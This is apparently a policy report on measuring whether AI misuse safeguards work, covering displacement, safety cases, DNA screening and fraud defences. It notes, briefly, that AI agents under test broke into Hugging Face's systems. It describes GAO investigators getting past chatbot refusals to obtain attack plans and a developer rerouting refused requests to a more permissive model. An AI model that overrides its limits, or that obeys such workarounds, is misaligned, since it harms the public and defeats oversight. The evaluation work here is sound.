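With the usual 5% significance test and 95% power, a three-group trial needs about 98 people per group to detect the 20-point effect of the unprotected model, about 168 to detect the 16-point effect of the safeguard, and about 1,700 to detect the 4 points of uplift that remain. A trial of ordinary size will therefore often find no significant difference between a protected model and no AI, even when the safeguard lets some uplift through.

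The 80% figure is also imprecise. With 168 people per group, its 95% interval would run from just under half of the uplift to more than all of it. (Removing more than all of it would mean that people did worse with the protected model than with no AI.) A company could conclude that the safeguard had worked, but not that it had removed 80% of the danger.

### When blocked users go elsewhere

A trial that confines people to one model measures the safeguard's effect on users of that model. Outside the trial, a blocked user may move to another account, model, tool or target, which is known as displacement.

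In the invented example, out of every 100 people who attempt the task, the safeguard stops 16 who would have succeeded with the unprotected model. If half of those 16 get an equally capable unprotected model elsewhere, those 8 succeed. The success rate rises from 14% to 22%, and the safeguard's benefit falls from 16 percentage points to 8.

| Share of the 16 who obtain an equal, unprotected model | Overall success rate | Points of uplift removed |
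|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 16 |
| A quarter | 18% | 12 |
| Half | 22% | 8 |
| All | 30% | 0 |

A survey of blocked users could understate how much of a safeguard's benefit is lost when people switch to another model. People who are good enough to succeed at the task may also be better than most at finding another model. If half of all blocked users switched, but 12 of the 16 capable of succeeding switched, the benefit would be only 4 points.

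The quality of the other model matters just as much. Suppose all 16 blocked users switch to a weaker model, and only 4 of them succeed with it. The success rate is then 18%, so the safeguard has still removed 12 points of uplift.

Researchers could measure some of this by adding a fourth group that starts with the protected model and may then use any other model it can find. The result would apply only until somebody released a better unprotected model.

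A test of a single company's safeguard can't detect how much harm would be prevented if every company had one. If five companies offer equally capable models, protecting one may prevent almost no harm because of displacement, as people can switch to an unprotected model, but protecting all five may prevent a great deal. Displacement is therefore a poor excuse for a company to do nothing, since the same reasoning would excuse all five.

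### GAO's covert test

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini without telling the companies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated October, reports that investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to requests about a homemade bomb and the other two to requests about an attack on the electrical grid. Safeguards responded in every case by refusing, removing information or suspending the account, but the investigators overcame them each time. Each chatbot produced an attack plan in under 12 hours.

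The investigators measured the time and skill needed to defeat a safeguard. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI and had planned to stop after 24 working hours if a platform gave them nothing useful. But they were professionals who had prepared for the task, so a real novice might have taken longer or given up. GAO itself notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

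Brinsa also reports that the prompts GAO had written in advance failed on all four platforms. A refusal test using only those prompts would have given every company a perfect score.

OpenAI's reply shows the same difference between counting bad responses and checking whether the user got a workable plan. According to Brinsa, OpenAI found that 3 of the 325 ChatGPT responses it reviewed fell short of its current policy. That is under 1%, yet GAO judged that the conversations had given it a workable plan. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that another count came from a company it does not name. The company told GAO that about a third of the replies to more than 300 prompts were harmless answers, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh of GAO replied that "those safeguards didn't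 work", because the investigators had got what they were after.

Walsh is right about whether the safeguards could be beaten, because a single success is enough to show that they could. The test gives much less information about how often they would fail. GAO tested each platform only once, as ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) points out. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5%. If all four platforms were equally hard to beat, four successes in four attempts would put the rate at 40% or more. The results can't be used to rank the companies, because GAO tried only one scenario on each platform and did not reveal which result came from which platform.

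GAO did more than most researchers to check whether the plans would work. Its investigators visited sites and consulted experts, including the commander of a bomb squad. They found some errors, such as roads in the wrong place in one case (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). The investigators did not build or attack anything, so "viable" is an expert judgment about a plan, as it was in Amazon's weapons study.

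The published summary reports no comparison with ordinary search, so the test did not measure uplift. According to the web page for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the information "wasn't new", but the platforms assembled it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. If so, the uplift was mainly in speed, but the summary gives no evidence that the work would otherwise have taken weeks or months. A second team could have tested the claim by working on the same scenarios with a search engine and the same 24-hour limit.

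Brinsa reports that one company suspended the investigators' account after the testing ended, and that two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day. GAO could not tell whether safeguards or errors caused the deletions. These responses came too late to keep the plans from the investigators. A late response to a real attacker could still prevent harm if the company also alerted the police, because a plan takes time to carry out. GAO's test could not show whether that would happen.

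All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the test. Google pointed out that GAO had used earlier models, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it keeps working on safety with each release. OpenAI acknowledged that work remains. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, but told GAO that it could not verify the findings, according to Mascaro. FedScoop reports that Anthropic also objected to the comparison between models and said it uses several layers of protection because it assumes any single one can fail.

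Layering safeguards is sensible, but in this test the investigators got through whatever layers each platform had. GAO could check the companies' claims of improvement by repeating the scenarios on current models with new testers. Reusing the old prompts would not be enough, because a company can block particular prompts without making its safeguard harder to beat.

### Anthropic's biological cases

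GAO's investigators stopped once they had a plan, but real users continue past that point, so a provider's records can show what they do after a refusal. Anthropic's September report describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development, but it does not assert that the researchers intended harm.

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request led investigators to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Its developer had added a fallback that sent requests to a rival company's model if Claude would refuse them.

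Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that had relayed the requests. The operator regained access within days. The developer then extended the rerouting and tested that sensitive prompts went to a more permissive model instead of Claude. The developer presented this work as a fix for needless refusals, and Claude wrote much of the code.

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked every exchange associated with the original request, so it did well by the weakest endpoint. The result was poor by the standard of displacement, because the operator had a rival model ready. Anthropic does not report how good that model's answers were, but if they were much worse, the classifier still reduced the help the scientists received. The research continued, and Claude later gave editorial help with papers about it.

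The ban's direct effect was to delay the operator by a few days. A provider could improve on that by finding returning users sooner, and measure its progress by the number of days a banned user stays away. A count of banned accounts can't measure this, because a user who returns and is banned again five times adds five to the count.

The bird flu researcher's case is more encouraging. The researcher used only two of Anthropic's weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and, after the company retired it, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concludes that its safeguards force such researchers onto weaker models and substantially limit how much the models help them.

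The researcher's choices fit this explanation. The researcher relied on Claude for weeks and presumably wanted the best model available, yet moved to another weak model after losing access to the first. But weaker models are also cheaper, and Anthropic's account does not describe any failed attempts by the researcher to use the stronger ones. The reduction in uplift is also Anthropic's own estimate. A better test would give similar research questions to two groups of scientists, one using the weak models and the other using an unprotected strong one, and have experts grade the results without knowing which group produced them.

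In the other three cases, the classifier let most or all of the work through. A reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, an entire grant application for research on a family of viruses that includes smallpox. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins that could lead to either medicines or weapons. Anthropic says it designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, and that this work fell outside that purpose.

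It would be wrong to count these three as failures to prevent harm, or the blocked grant application as a prevented attack, because nobody has shown that any of the five projects would have hurt anyone. The cases are good evidence of how a safeguard changes users' behaviour, which is the question that displacement raises, but they provide no evidence about the strongest endpoint.

### Removing hacking knowledge from Kimi K3.1 Pro

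Classifiers and bans work only while the provider runs the model, because anyone who can download the weights can run it without them. In October 2026 Moonshot tried a safeguard built into the weights by removing cyberattack material from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model before releasing it.

In Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, its new Kimi model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without the safeguards, according to a Reuters report relayed in InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). This is the right comparison for isolating the safeguards' effect, since the two versions differed in the protection being tested. The previous Kimi model scored 33%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

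These three scores can be compared in the same way as those from the three-group trial, with the older model in place of no AI. The unfiltered version scored 57.5 points higher than the older model, and filtering removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. Someone who switched from the older model to the filtered one would still gain 48 points.

The effect on an attacker depends on why the model fails. The filtered version fails twice as often, on 19% of attempts instead of 9.5%. If failures occur at random, an attacker can try again and needs only about 12% more attempts for each success. If the filtered model always fails at the same difficult tasks, retrying won't help, and the filtering could greatly hinder any attack that requires those tasks. The overall score doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

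Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would push hacking capability beyond what already exists, which is a more modest goal than preventing misuse. To judge the model against that aim, researchers would have to compare it with the strongest other models available to attackers, not with an unfiltered version of itself.

Soon after the announcement, Maier (2026) noted in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check the figures until it released the weights. The company released them in November, so outsiders can now test the released model's score of 81%, but they would need the unfiltered version to check its 90.5%. They could also measure how much time and money it takes to restore the missing skills by training the model further, which neither score shows. For open weights, this is the equivalent of the time needed to defeat a safeguard.

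### From test results to a risk estimate

For common crimes such as fraud, a company might be able to observe the harm that a safeguard prevents. It could switch on a new classifier for randomly chosen accounts first, and compare the losses that victims trace to each group. This won't work for rare disasters. Suppose an attack would happen once in 50 years on average, and a safeguard halves the rate. The chance of a decade without an attack rises from about 82% to about 90%, so such a decade would be almost as likely without the safeguard.

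Companies therefore have to argue from tests to an estimate of risk. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Engineers already write them for hazardous systems such as nuclear plants. For a safeguard against misuse, the argument could run as follows:

1. Name the harm, the likely attackers and the level of risk that the company considers acceptable.
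2. Estimate how many people will attempt it in a year.
3. Use a three-group trial to estimate how many would succeed without AI, with the unprotected model and with the protected one.
4. Add back those who would succeed by moving to another model.
5. Add back those who would reach the model by a route on which the safeguard isn't running.
6. Multiply the number of successes by the harm each would do, and compare the result with the acceptable level.

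Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt the task in the invented example. At the success rates in the trial, 300 would succeed with the unprotected model and 140 with the protected one, so the safeguard seems to prevent 160 successes. If half the people it stops find a model elsewhere that is as useful as the unprotected one, the success rate with the safeguard rises to 22%. Now suppose the safeguard is also missing from one route to the model, which 100 of the 1,000 people use. The other 900 produce 198 successes and these 100 produce 30, for a total of 228. The safeguard then prevents 72 successes a year, less than half of what the trial suggested.

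Even that assumes that attackers use the unprotected route only by chance. If they learn about it, many more will choose it.

A safeguard can fail because it isn't running on all the traffic it should cover. Anthropic first released models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025, but from then until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on 133 million chats with contractors, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. Testing how well the classifiers recognise dangerous requests would not have revealed this, because they were not running on those chats. After Anthropic found the gap, it changed its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, although the rating did not rise above "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report.

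In a safety case, new evidence about a safeguard should change the estimate of risk, as it did here. Outsiders will find it harder to judge whether the new rating is right. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* reports that Anthropic formalised its argument about misaligned AI more fully than its argument about chemical and biological weapons. Without explicit steps, readers can't tell how many unfiltered contractor chats it would have taken to raise the rating further.

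Explicit numbers can seem more precise than they are. The estimate of 228 successes depends partly on guesses about how many attackers there are and how many would switch models, and a company that writes its own safety case can choose favourable guesses. But when the numbers are stated, readers can dispute them and check which guesses matter most. If a quarter of the people the safeguard stopped found another model, instead of half, the total would fall from 228 to 192. If all of them did, the total would be 300, and even a much better classifier would not reduce it.

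A safety case should also state what would make it invalid. A new public method that defeats the safeguard in minutes would undermine the trial result, and the release of an equally capable unprotected model would undermine the estimate of displacement. In either case the company would have to redo the argument with new evidence, even if its own model had not changed.

### The cost of blocking legitimate users

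A model that refused every question about biology would pass any test of whether it refuses harmful biology requests, but it would be useless to doctors. Even a very accurate classifier can block far more legitimate users than malicious ones, because legitimate users are so much more common.

Suppose a provider receives a million biology requests, of which 100 come from people who mean harm. A classifier that catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest will stop 90 harmful requests and about 20,000 legitimate ones, or roughly 220 legitimate requests for each harmful one. If it wrongly blocked only 0.1%, it would stop about 1,000 legitimate requests. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the 90 harmful requests would have led to and what the legitimate users were trying to do.

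Most work appears to be legitimate, even among users who might seem suspicious. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

Safeguards can block people who are defending themselves against an attack. A letter on access to AI models, published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), describes a company that was breached by an OpenAI model and had to rely on a Chinese model because refusals hindered its use of American ones. The senators were arguing that uncertain access to American models helps China, and one case doesn't show how often this happens. But it is a clear example of refusals displacing a legitimate user to another model. If refusals slow a company's response to an intrusion, that harm should be weighed against the harm the safeguard prevents.

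Anthropic concludes from its biological cases that a classifier alone can't both allow beneficial research and prevent harm, because it can't reliably identify a user's intent. The company favours giving the strongest biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has verified. With verification, the safeguard could block fewer scientists by mistake, but testing it would also require measuring how many impostors get verified and how many genuine researchers can't, perhaps because they work at a small or unfamiliar institution.

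The three-group trial could also measure how much the safeguard hinders legitimate work. While some participants attempt the proxy for a dangerous task, researchers could ask working scientists or security staff to do part of their normal job with no AI, with the unprotected model or with the protected one. If the safeguard removed 80% of the uplift on the dangerous task and 5% of the uplift on legitimate work, it would be easy to defend. If it removed 80% of both, the company could have got much the same result by releasing a weaker model.

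## What would show that defences outside the model work?

A classifier can't stop someone who downloads a model and runs it themselves. AISI estimates that downloadable models trail the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten. The credit-rating company Moody's cited this estimate in a report described in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026). If the estimate is right, within about half a year attackers will be able to do most of what today's strongest models can do, without any company monitoring their use.

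Defences outside the model still work in that situation, because they act on the attack. A company can fix the flaw that an intruder needs, a DNA supplier can refuse an order, and a bank can hold a payment. These defences are also easier to evaluate in one respect: researchers testing whether a bank's new check reduces fraud can count all fraud losses without finding out which criminals used AI. They have to repeat the measurement as attackers' tools improve.

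### Finding flaws and fixing them

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, gives selected companies and open-source developers access to Claude Mythos Preview so they can find flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and reports flaws to the people who maintain the code. It tracks these reports on a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Number at 2 November 2026 |
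|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |
| Fix installed by most users | Unknown |
| Attacks prevented | Unknown |

The 5,087 reports include 3,225 that Anthropic sent without an outside review, so some of them may be false alarms.

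A week later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gave a much lower number of repairs. It found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Only 15 of those were new since early September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in the same period. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that another 4,866 flaws were with maintainers.

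*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains why its two counts of fixed flaws, 217 and 629, differ. The 217 includes only flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger, while the 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to Anthropic. The 629 is therefore the better count of repairs, and it is about 12% of the flaws reported. Neither count includes fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco made in their own products. There could be many of these, since Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

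Even a complete count of fixes would not show how much harm they prevented. The best endpoint is the number of successful attacks. The next best is how long systems stay exposed, which for one flaw in one organisation is

exposed time = date the fix is installed − date attackers can first use the flaw.

Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to exploit, and 107 days to patch others. The security company Rapid7 found that attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average in the third quarter of 2026 (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). If both figures applied to the same flaw, an organisation would be exposed for 84 days. Finding more flaws doesn't shorten that period. It can temporarily create new exposure, because publishing a fix shows attackers where the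 flaw was, and they can exploit it against anyone who hasn't installed the fix.

The Moody's figures come from data collected in February 2026, before Glasswing began, so they could serve as a baseline. If the median fell to 40 days by February 2027, that would be evidence of faster repair, though not of what caused it.

Some measures of exposure can make firms look slower at fixing flaws than they are. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports that between 86% and 97% of the serious flaws still open at 1,293 firms were more than 90 days old. A firm can fix most flaws quickly and still have mostly old ones open, because the few it doesn't fix quickly accumulate. Suppose 100 flaws appear each month, and a firm fixes 90 of them after a week and the other 10 after two years. On a typical day it has about 260 open flaws, and 80% of them are over 90 days old.

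VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them, which it takes as a sign that the flaws are of little use to attackers. If attackers had exploited these flaws at the 1.4% rate for all recorded flaws, they would have exploited about six, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in twenty. But the number would also be low if users installed the fixes before attackers could exploit the flaws. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) found that attackers concentrate on a small, high-impact subset of flaws, so 629 fixes could prevent several major attacks or none.

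Looking for flaws is still worthwhile, because maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has found. Fixes also take time to write, so a low number of fixes after seven months doesn't show that the reports were useless. The published entries include flaws in Linux and OpenSSL, which run on a vast number of machines. The ledger also contains over 1,600 findings marked as duplicates. If other people found some of these flaws independently, attackers could find them too, which makes the repairs more urgent. But some of the repairs would then have happened without Anthropic, so the project contributed less than the number of fixes suggests.

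The objection to this defence is that too many reports can slow down repair. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he assessed, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine were undecided. Every false report takes time that a maintainer could have spent on a real flaw. Anthropic accepts in *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it is limited by how fast people can check the findings.

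Anthropic's backlog of confirmed flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report would make a fair experiment possible. Among flaws of similar severity, Anthropic could choose at random which to report first, then compare how long systems stayed exposed in the two groups. Attacks would be too rare to use as the outcome, because detecting a fall in the share of flaws exploited from 1.4% to 0.7% would take about 5,500 flaws per group, by the formula used earlier for human trials.

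The ledger could also help identify attacks that a faster repair might have prevented. It lists a digital fingerprint of each finding before the details are public. If attackers later exploit one of these flaws, outsiders could use the fingerprint to check that Anthropic already knew about it.

### Screening DNA orders

Most people who want to build a biological design have to buy synthetic DNA, and many suppliers use software to check orders against known dangerous sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested whether this software could recognise harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. The study used roughly 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The software flagged nearly all the original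 proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones.

The team then developed patches for the software. A companion paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reports that the patched tools detected an average of 97% of the redesigned proteins that seemed most likely to work.

Nobody made the proteins, so "most likely to work" was a computer's prediction. Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University pointed out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening for genes* that many of the designs may be impossible or too difficult to produce. The 3% figure could therefore overstate the danger from missed designs. It could also understate the danger, because the 97% doesn't cover designs that the computer rated as unlikely to work, and some of those might work.

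*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, gives some reassurance. It cites a laboratory test on harmless proteins, which suggested that current design tools may not be good enough to hide a protein from the patched software and keep it working. The researchers also tested four patched screening tools on much shorter pieces of DNA. Two reliably recognised pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), and the other two improved after an upgrade. But the researchers tested only designs that at least three of the four tools had already flagged at full length, so the results provide little evidence about the designs that are hardest to detect. Several co-authors work for companies that make DNA or screening software, so an independent test is desirable.

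A supplier's defence depends on staff as well as software, because someone has to follow up on flagged orders and check who the customer is. A better endpoint is therefore the share of dangerous test orders that a supplier ships. MIT researchers ran a test of this kind in October 2023 and concluded that nearly all screening practices had failed, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. DC Journal gives the count as 36 of 38 suppliers. This doesn't contradict the 97% figure, because the 2023 test measured what suppliers shipped and the later one measured what improved software could recognise two years on. Showing progress would require repeating the 2023 test, since the two figures measure different things.

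EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a broader test in which testers pose as different kinds of customer and order sequences that carry different levels of risk. The test can show whether a supplier failed because its software didn't flag the order or because its staff ignored the warning.

Screening can also displace dangerous orders to suppliers that would not stop them. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, propose targets for 2030, including that more than 80% of suppliers screen orders and that 90% correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applied only to suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would stop a dangerous order. A buyer who knew which suppliers made up the other 28% could order from one of them, so another target is that outsiders should find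 it hard to tell which suppliers these are. If suppliers also report suspicious orders, a buyer who tries several is likely to come to the authorities' attention before finding one that ships.

A US policy issued on 5 November 2026 could produce better evidence. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, federally funded researchers will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will run its own tests of suppliers and their software. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, so NIST could test the same suppliers before and after. NIST should also test suppliers that serve only private customers, which the policy does not cover. Otherwise, even a perfect result would not rule out dangerous orders going to uncertified suppliers.

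### Stopping fraudulent payments

A bank can delay an unusual payment, call the customer back before sending it, or show a warning. The right measure of whether these defences work is how much money customers lose, including money they send by other routes and subtracting anything the bank recovers. Held payments and warnings are easy to count, but those counts don't measure losses.

Delaying a payment gives the victim time to think or talk to someone, but the fraudster can also use that time to talk to the victim. Suppose 100 customers are about to send money to a fraudster and 30 cancel during a one-day hold, but 20 of those 30 pay the same fraudster within a month. The delay prevented 10 losses, but a study that stopped after a day would count 30.

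In a call-back check, the bank or the paying company calls a number it already has on file to confirm the request. Nobody has to recognise a fake voice, so the check should hold up fairly well as fakes improve. At Arup, a call to the finance chief's usual number would probably have exposed the deepfake meeting. But people in a hurry skip the call, so a fair test should include every payment the rule covers, even those where nobody made the call. Otherwise it only measures how well the check works when people follow the rule.

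Warnings are the easiest of these defences to test, because a bank can show a new warning to a random half of its customers. The trial would have to be large, since few customers are defrauded in any year. If the warning cut the number of customers who lose money from 48 to 40 in every 10,000, the bank would need about 178,000 customers in each group for the same 95% power as before, and a big bank has that many. The FBI could run a similar test on its calls to people in the middle of a cryptocurrency scam. When it can't reach everyone at once, it could call them in random order and compare what people lose before and after their turn comes.

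A single intercepted payment is weaker evidence. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker broke into a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. The customer presumably kept the money, but Anthropic doesn't report whether the bank's existing checks would have caught the transfer, or how many other frauds the model missed.

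### A staged rollout

Banks can't always randomise customers, because a call-back rule may require new procedures for all staff. But banks can introduce the rule at different times, and researchers can compare those that have it with those still waiting. In the following invented example, a "loss" is a case in which a customer loses money to fraud.

| Losses per 10,000 customers | Year before | Year after | Change |
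|---|---|---|---|
| Banks with the new check | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| Banks without it | 52 | 50 | −2 |

Subtracting the change at the banks without the check, as in the earlier comparison of two fraud gangs, gives an estimated effect of

(40 − 50) − (50 − 52) = −8,

or 8 fewer losses per 10,000 customers.

This assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the check, losses would also have fallen by 2 at the banks that introduced it. The two groups don't need to start at the same level. The assumption would fail if banks adopted the check because they had just had an unusually bad year, since their losses would probably have fallen anyway. It is more believable if losses in the two groups rose and fell together over several earlier years, although something could still have changed in the year of the rollout. Choosing at random which banks go first would be better still, provided there are enough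 banks. With only six, one bad year at one bank could produce the whole result, however many customers the banks have.

Displacement can make the check look more effective than it is. Suppose the check drives some fraudsters to the unprotected banks, where they cause 3 extra losses per 10,000 customers. Without those extra losses, the rate at the unprotected banks would have fallen by 5, from 52 to 47. If the rate at the protected banks would also have fallen by 5 without the check, it would have ended the year at 45. It ended at 40, so the check prevented 5 losses per 10,000 customers at those banks, not 8.

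The benefit to the public is smaller again. If the two groups of banks have equal numbers of customers, 3 of the 5 prevented losses have reappeared at the unprotected banks, which leaves a net reduction of 2. In general, if the check prevents *a* losses at protected banks and moves *d* of them to unprotected ones,

estimated effect = a + d, and net benefit = a − d.

Displacement therefore raises the estimate while reducing the real benefit. In this example the estimate is four times too high.

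The comparison can also understate what the check achieved. If fraudsters decide that the whole country has become too difficult and stop targeting it, losses will fall at unprotected banks as well.

Researchers can look for displacement by adding up losses across all banks, and by seeing whether losses at banks without the check rise as more of their competitors introduce it. A comparison with a country that has no rollout would help show what would have happened to those banks without one. Once every bank has the check, fraudsters may still move to gift cards or cryptocurrency, so the total should include losses that don't involve a bank transfer.

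## Why is good evidence scarce, and will reporting laws and audits supply it?

Banks already record what customers lose to fraud, so a bank that wants to test a new warning has most of the data it needs. Evidence about other kinds of misuse is harder to get, for several unrelated reasons. Requiring companies to report attacks provides no evidence about attacks that haven't happened yet, and faster laboratory trials won't help anyone find a criminal who runs a model at home.

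### Why the evidence is missing

The worst kinds of misuse are rare, and a few quiet years reveal little about them. If attacks happen at a steady average rate, then after *t* years without one, the highest rate that the record can't rule out with 95% confidence is about

3 ÷ *t* attacks a year.

ChatGPT has been public for four years. Even if nobody used a chatbot to help carry out a biological attack in that time, the true rate could be as high as three attacks every four years. Near misses are more common than disasters, and Ezell and colleagues note that reporting systems in aviation, healthcare and industry collect reports of both. But researchers can use near misses to estimate the risk of a disaster only if they know roughly how often a near miss becomes a disaster.

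Attackers also hide what they do, and victims can't report a theft they don't know about. According to Anthropic, the Russian group behind the hotel intrusions took over victims' WhatsApp accounts and suppressed read receipts so that the victims wouldn't notice it copying their conversations.

Sometimes a reporting duty can't produce a log because nobody kept one. The attacker may have run a downloaded model or used a commercial service that promises customers it will store nothing.

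More logs would not be enough to tell legitimate work from harmful work, because investigators need to know who the user is and what happened afterwards. One extortionist in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reporting security flaws, of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies the extortionist had broken into. If that is true, the early work may have looked much the same whether it ended in a reward or a ransom demand.

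Victims may keep quiet to avoid embarrassment, lawsuits or lost customers. An AI company that publishes proof that its model helped a criminal gives that proof to anyone who wants to sue. Victims' silence matters because they can know things that the company doesn't. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That was a loss of control, not misuse, but it shows how a company can depend on a victim's report. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI claims to have learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch, days later.

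Ethics limits what researchers can test, regardless of funding. Romero-Severson and colleagues needed a review board's approval even to experiment with harmless bacteria at Los Alamos. Some results are also unsafe to publish. A precise account of which advice helped novices most would let other scientists check a trial, but would also help attackers.

Finally, running a trial and publishing its results takes longer than a model stays current. Romero-Severson and colleagues write that studies like theirs can take months to plan and run. Their paper, dated December 2025, tested OpenAI's o1, which was about a year old by then. Active Site published the results of its mid-2025 trial in February 2026, roughly half a year after the last session.

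### What the rules ask for

Reporting laws could help where misuse goes unreported and, to some extent, where logs are missing. Audits could help check companies' claims about their safeguards. The main rules differ widely in what they would reveal about misuse.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Does a user's misuse count? | Counterfactual | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | A death or other serious harm | Yes, if it leads to such harm | Not explicitly | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
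| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier (the most powerful) models | Catastrophic harm, loss of control, tampering with a model | Mostly only at catastrophic scale | Partly, through exclusions | The state's Office of Emergency Services, which can pass reports on |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Similar to California's | Mostly only at catastrophic scale | Definitions partly aligned with California's | The state's Department of Financial Services |
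| White House accord | Internal teams and external auditors | None; they check safety controls | Controls cover hacking, biological and chemical threats | No | A committee of the company's board |

### Europe

The EU's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. Article 73 applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring. In 2025 the European Commission expected this duty to start in August 2026. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (Prighter, *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*). The Article 55 duty is the one that matters for most misuse of chatbots, but the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 (2025) does not cover it.

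The act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). The definition doesn't exclude crimes by users, and one death is enough. A shooting like the one at Florida State University could therefore qualify if it happened in Europe and the provider accepted that its chatbot had indirectly led to it.

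A provider has good reasons not to accept a causal link between its model and the harm, and the definition of a serious incident doesn't explain how to test for one. On 4 November 2025 the European Commission published a reporting template that follows the EU AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). The Commission also said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*), which removes one reason not to report.

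The third draft of the code called for the "chain of events" behind an incident and an analysis of its root causes, but Ezell and colleagues found that the EU had not described how to do this analysis. Even a good analysis might explain only why a safeguard let a request through, not what the person would have done if the safeguard had blocked it. Outsiders may also learn little from the reports, which go to different parts of the EU system. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine or publish them.

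### California

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, it requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses imminent danger. Most of the incidents it covers involve the developer's control of its model, such as tampering or a model that evades safeguards. Misuse of a working model counts mainly if it causes catastrophic harm, which an analysis for the California State Assembly describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

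That threshold is far above the harm in any case documented by police, victims or companies. Even the $893 million in combined losses from all the complaints that the FBI labelled as AI related in 2025 would fall short of it. The statute also treats a cyberattack as catastrophic only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. People approved the main steps of GTG-1002's campaign, so the campaign might not have qualified, however much damage it did.

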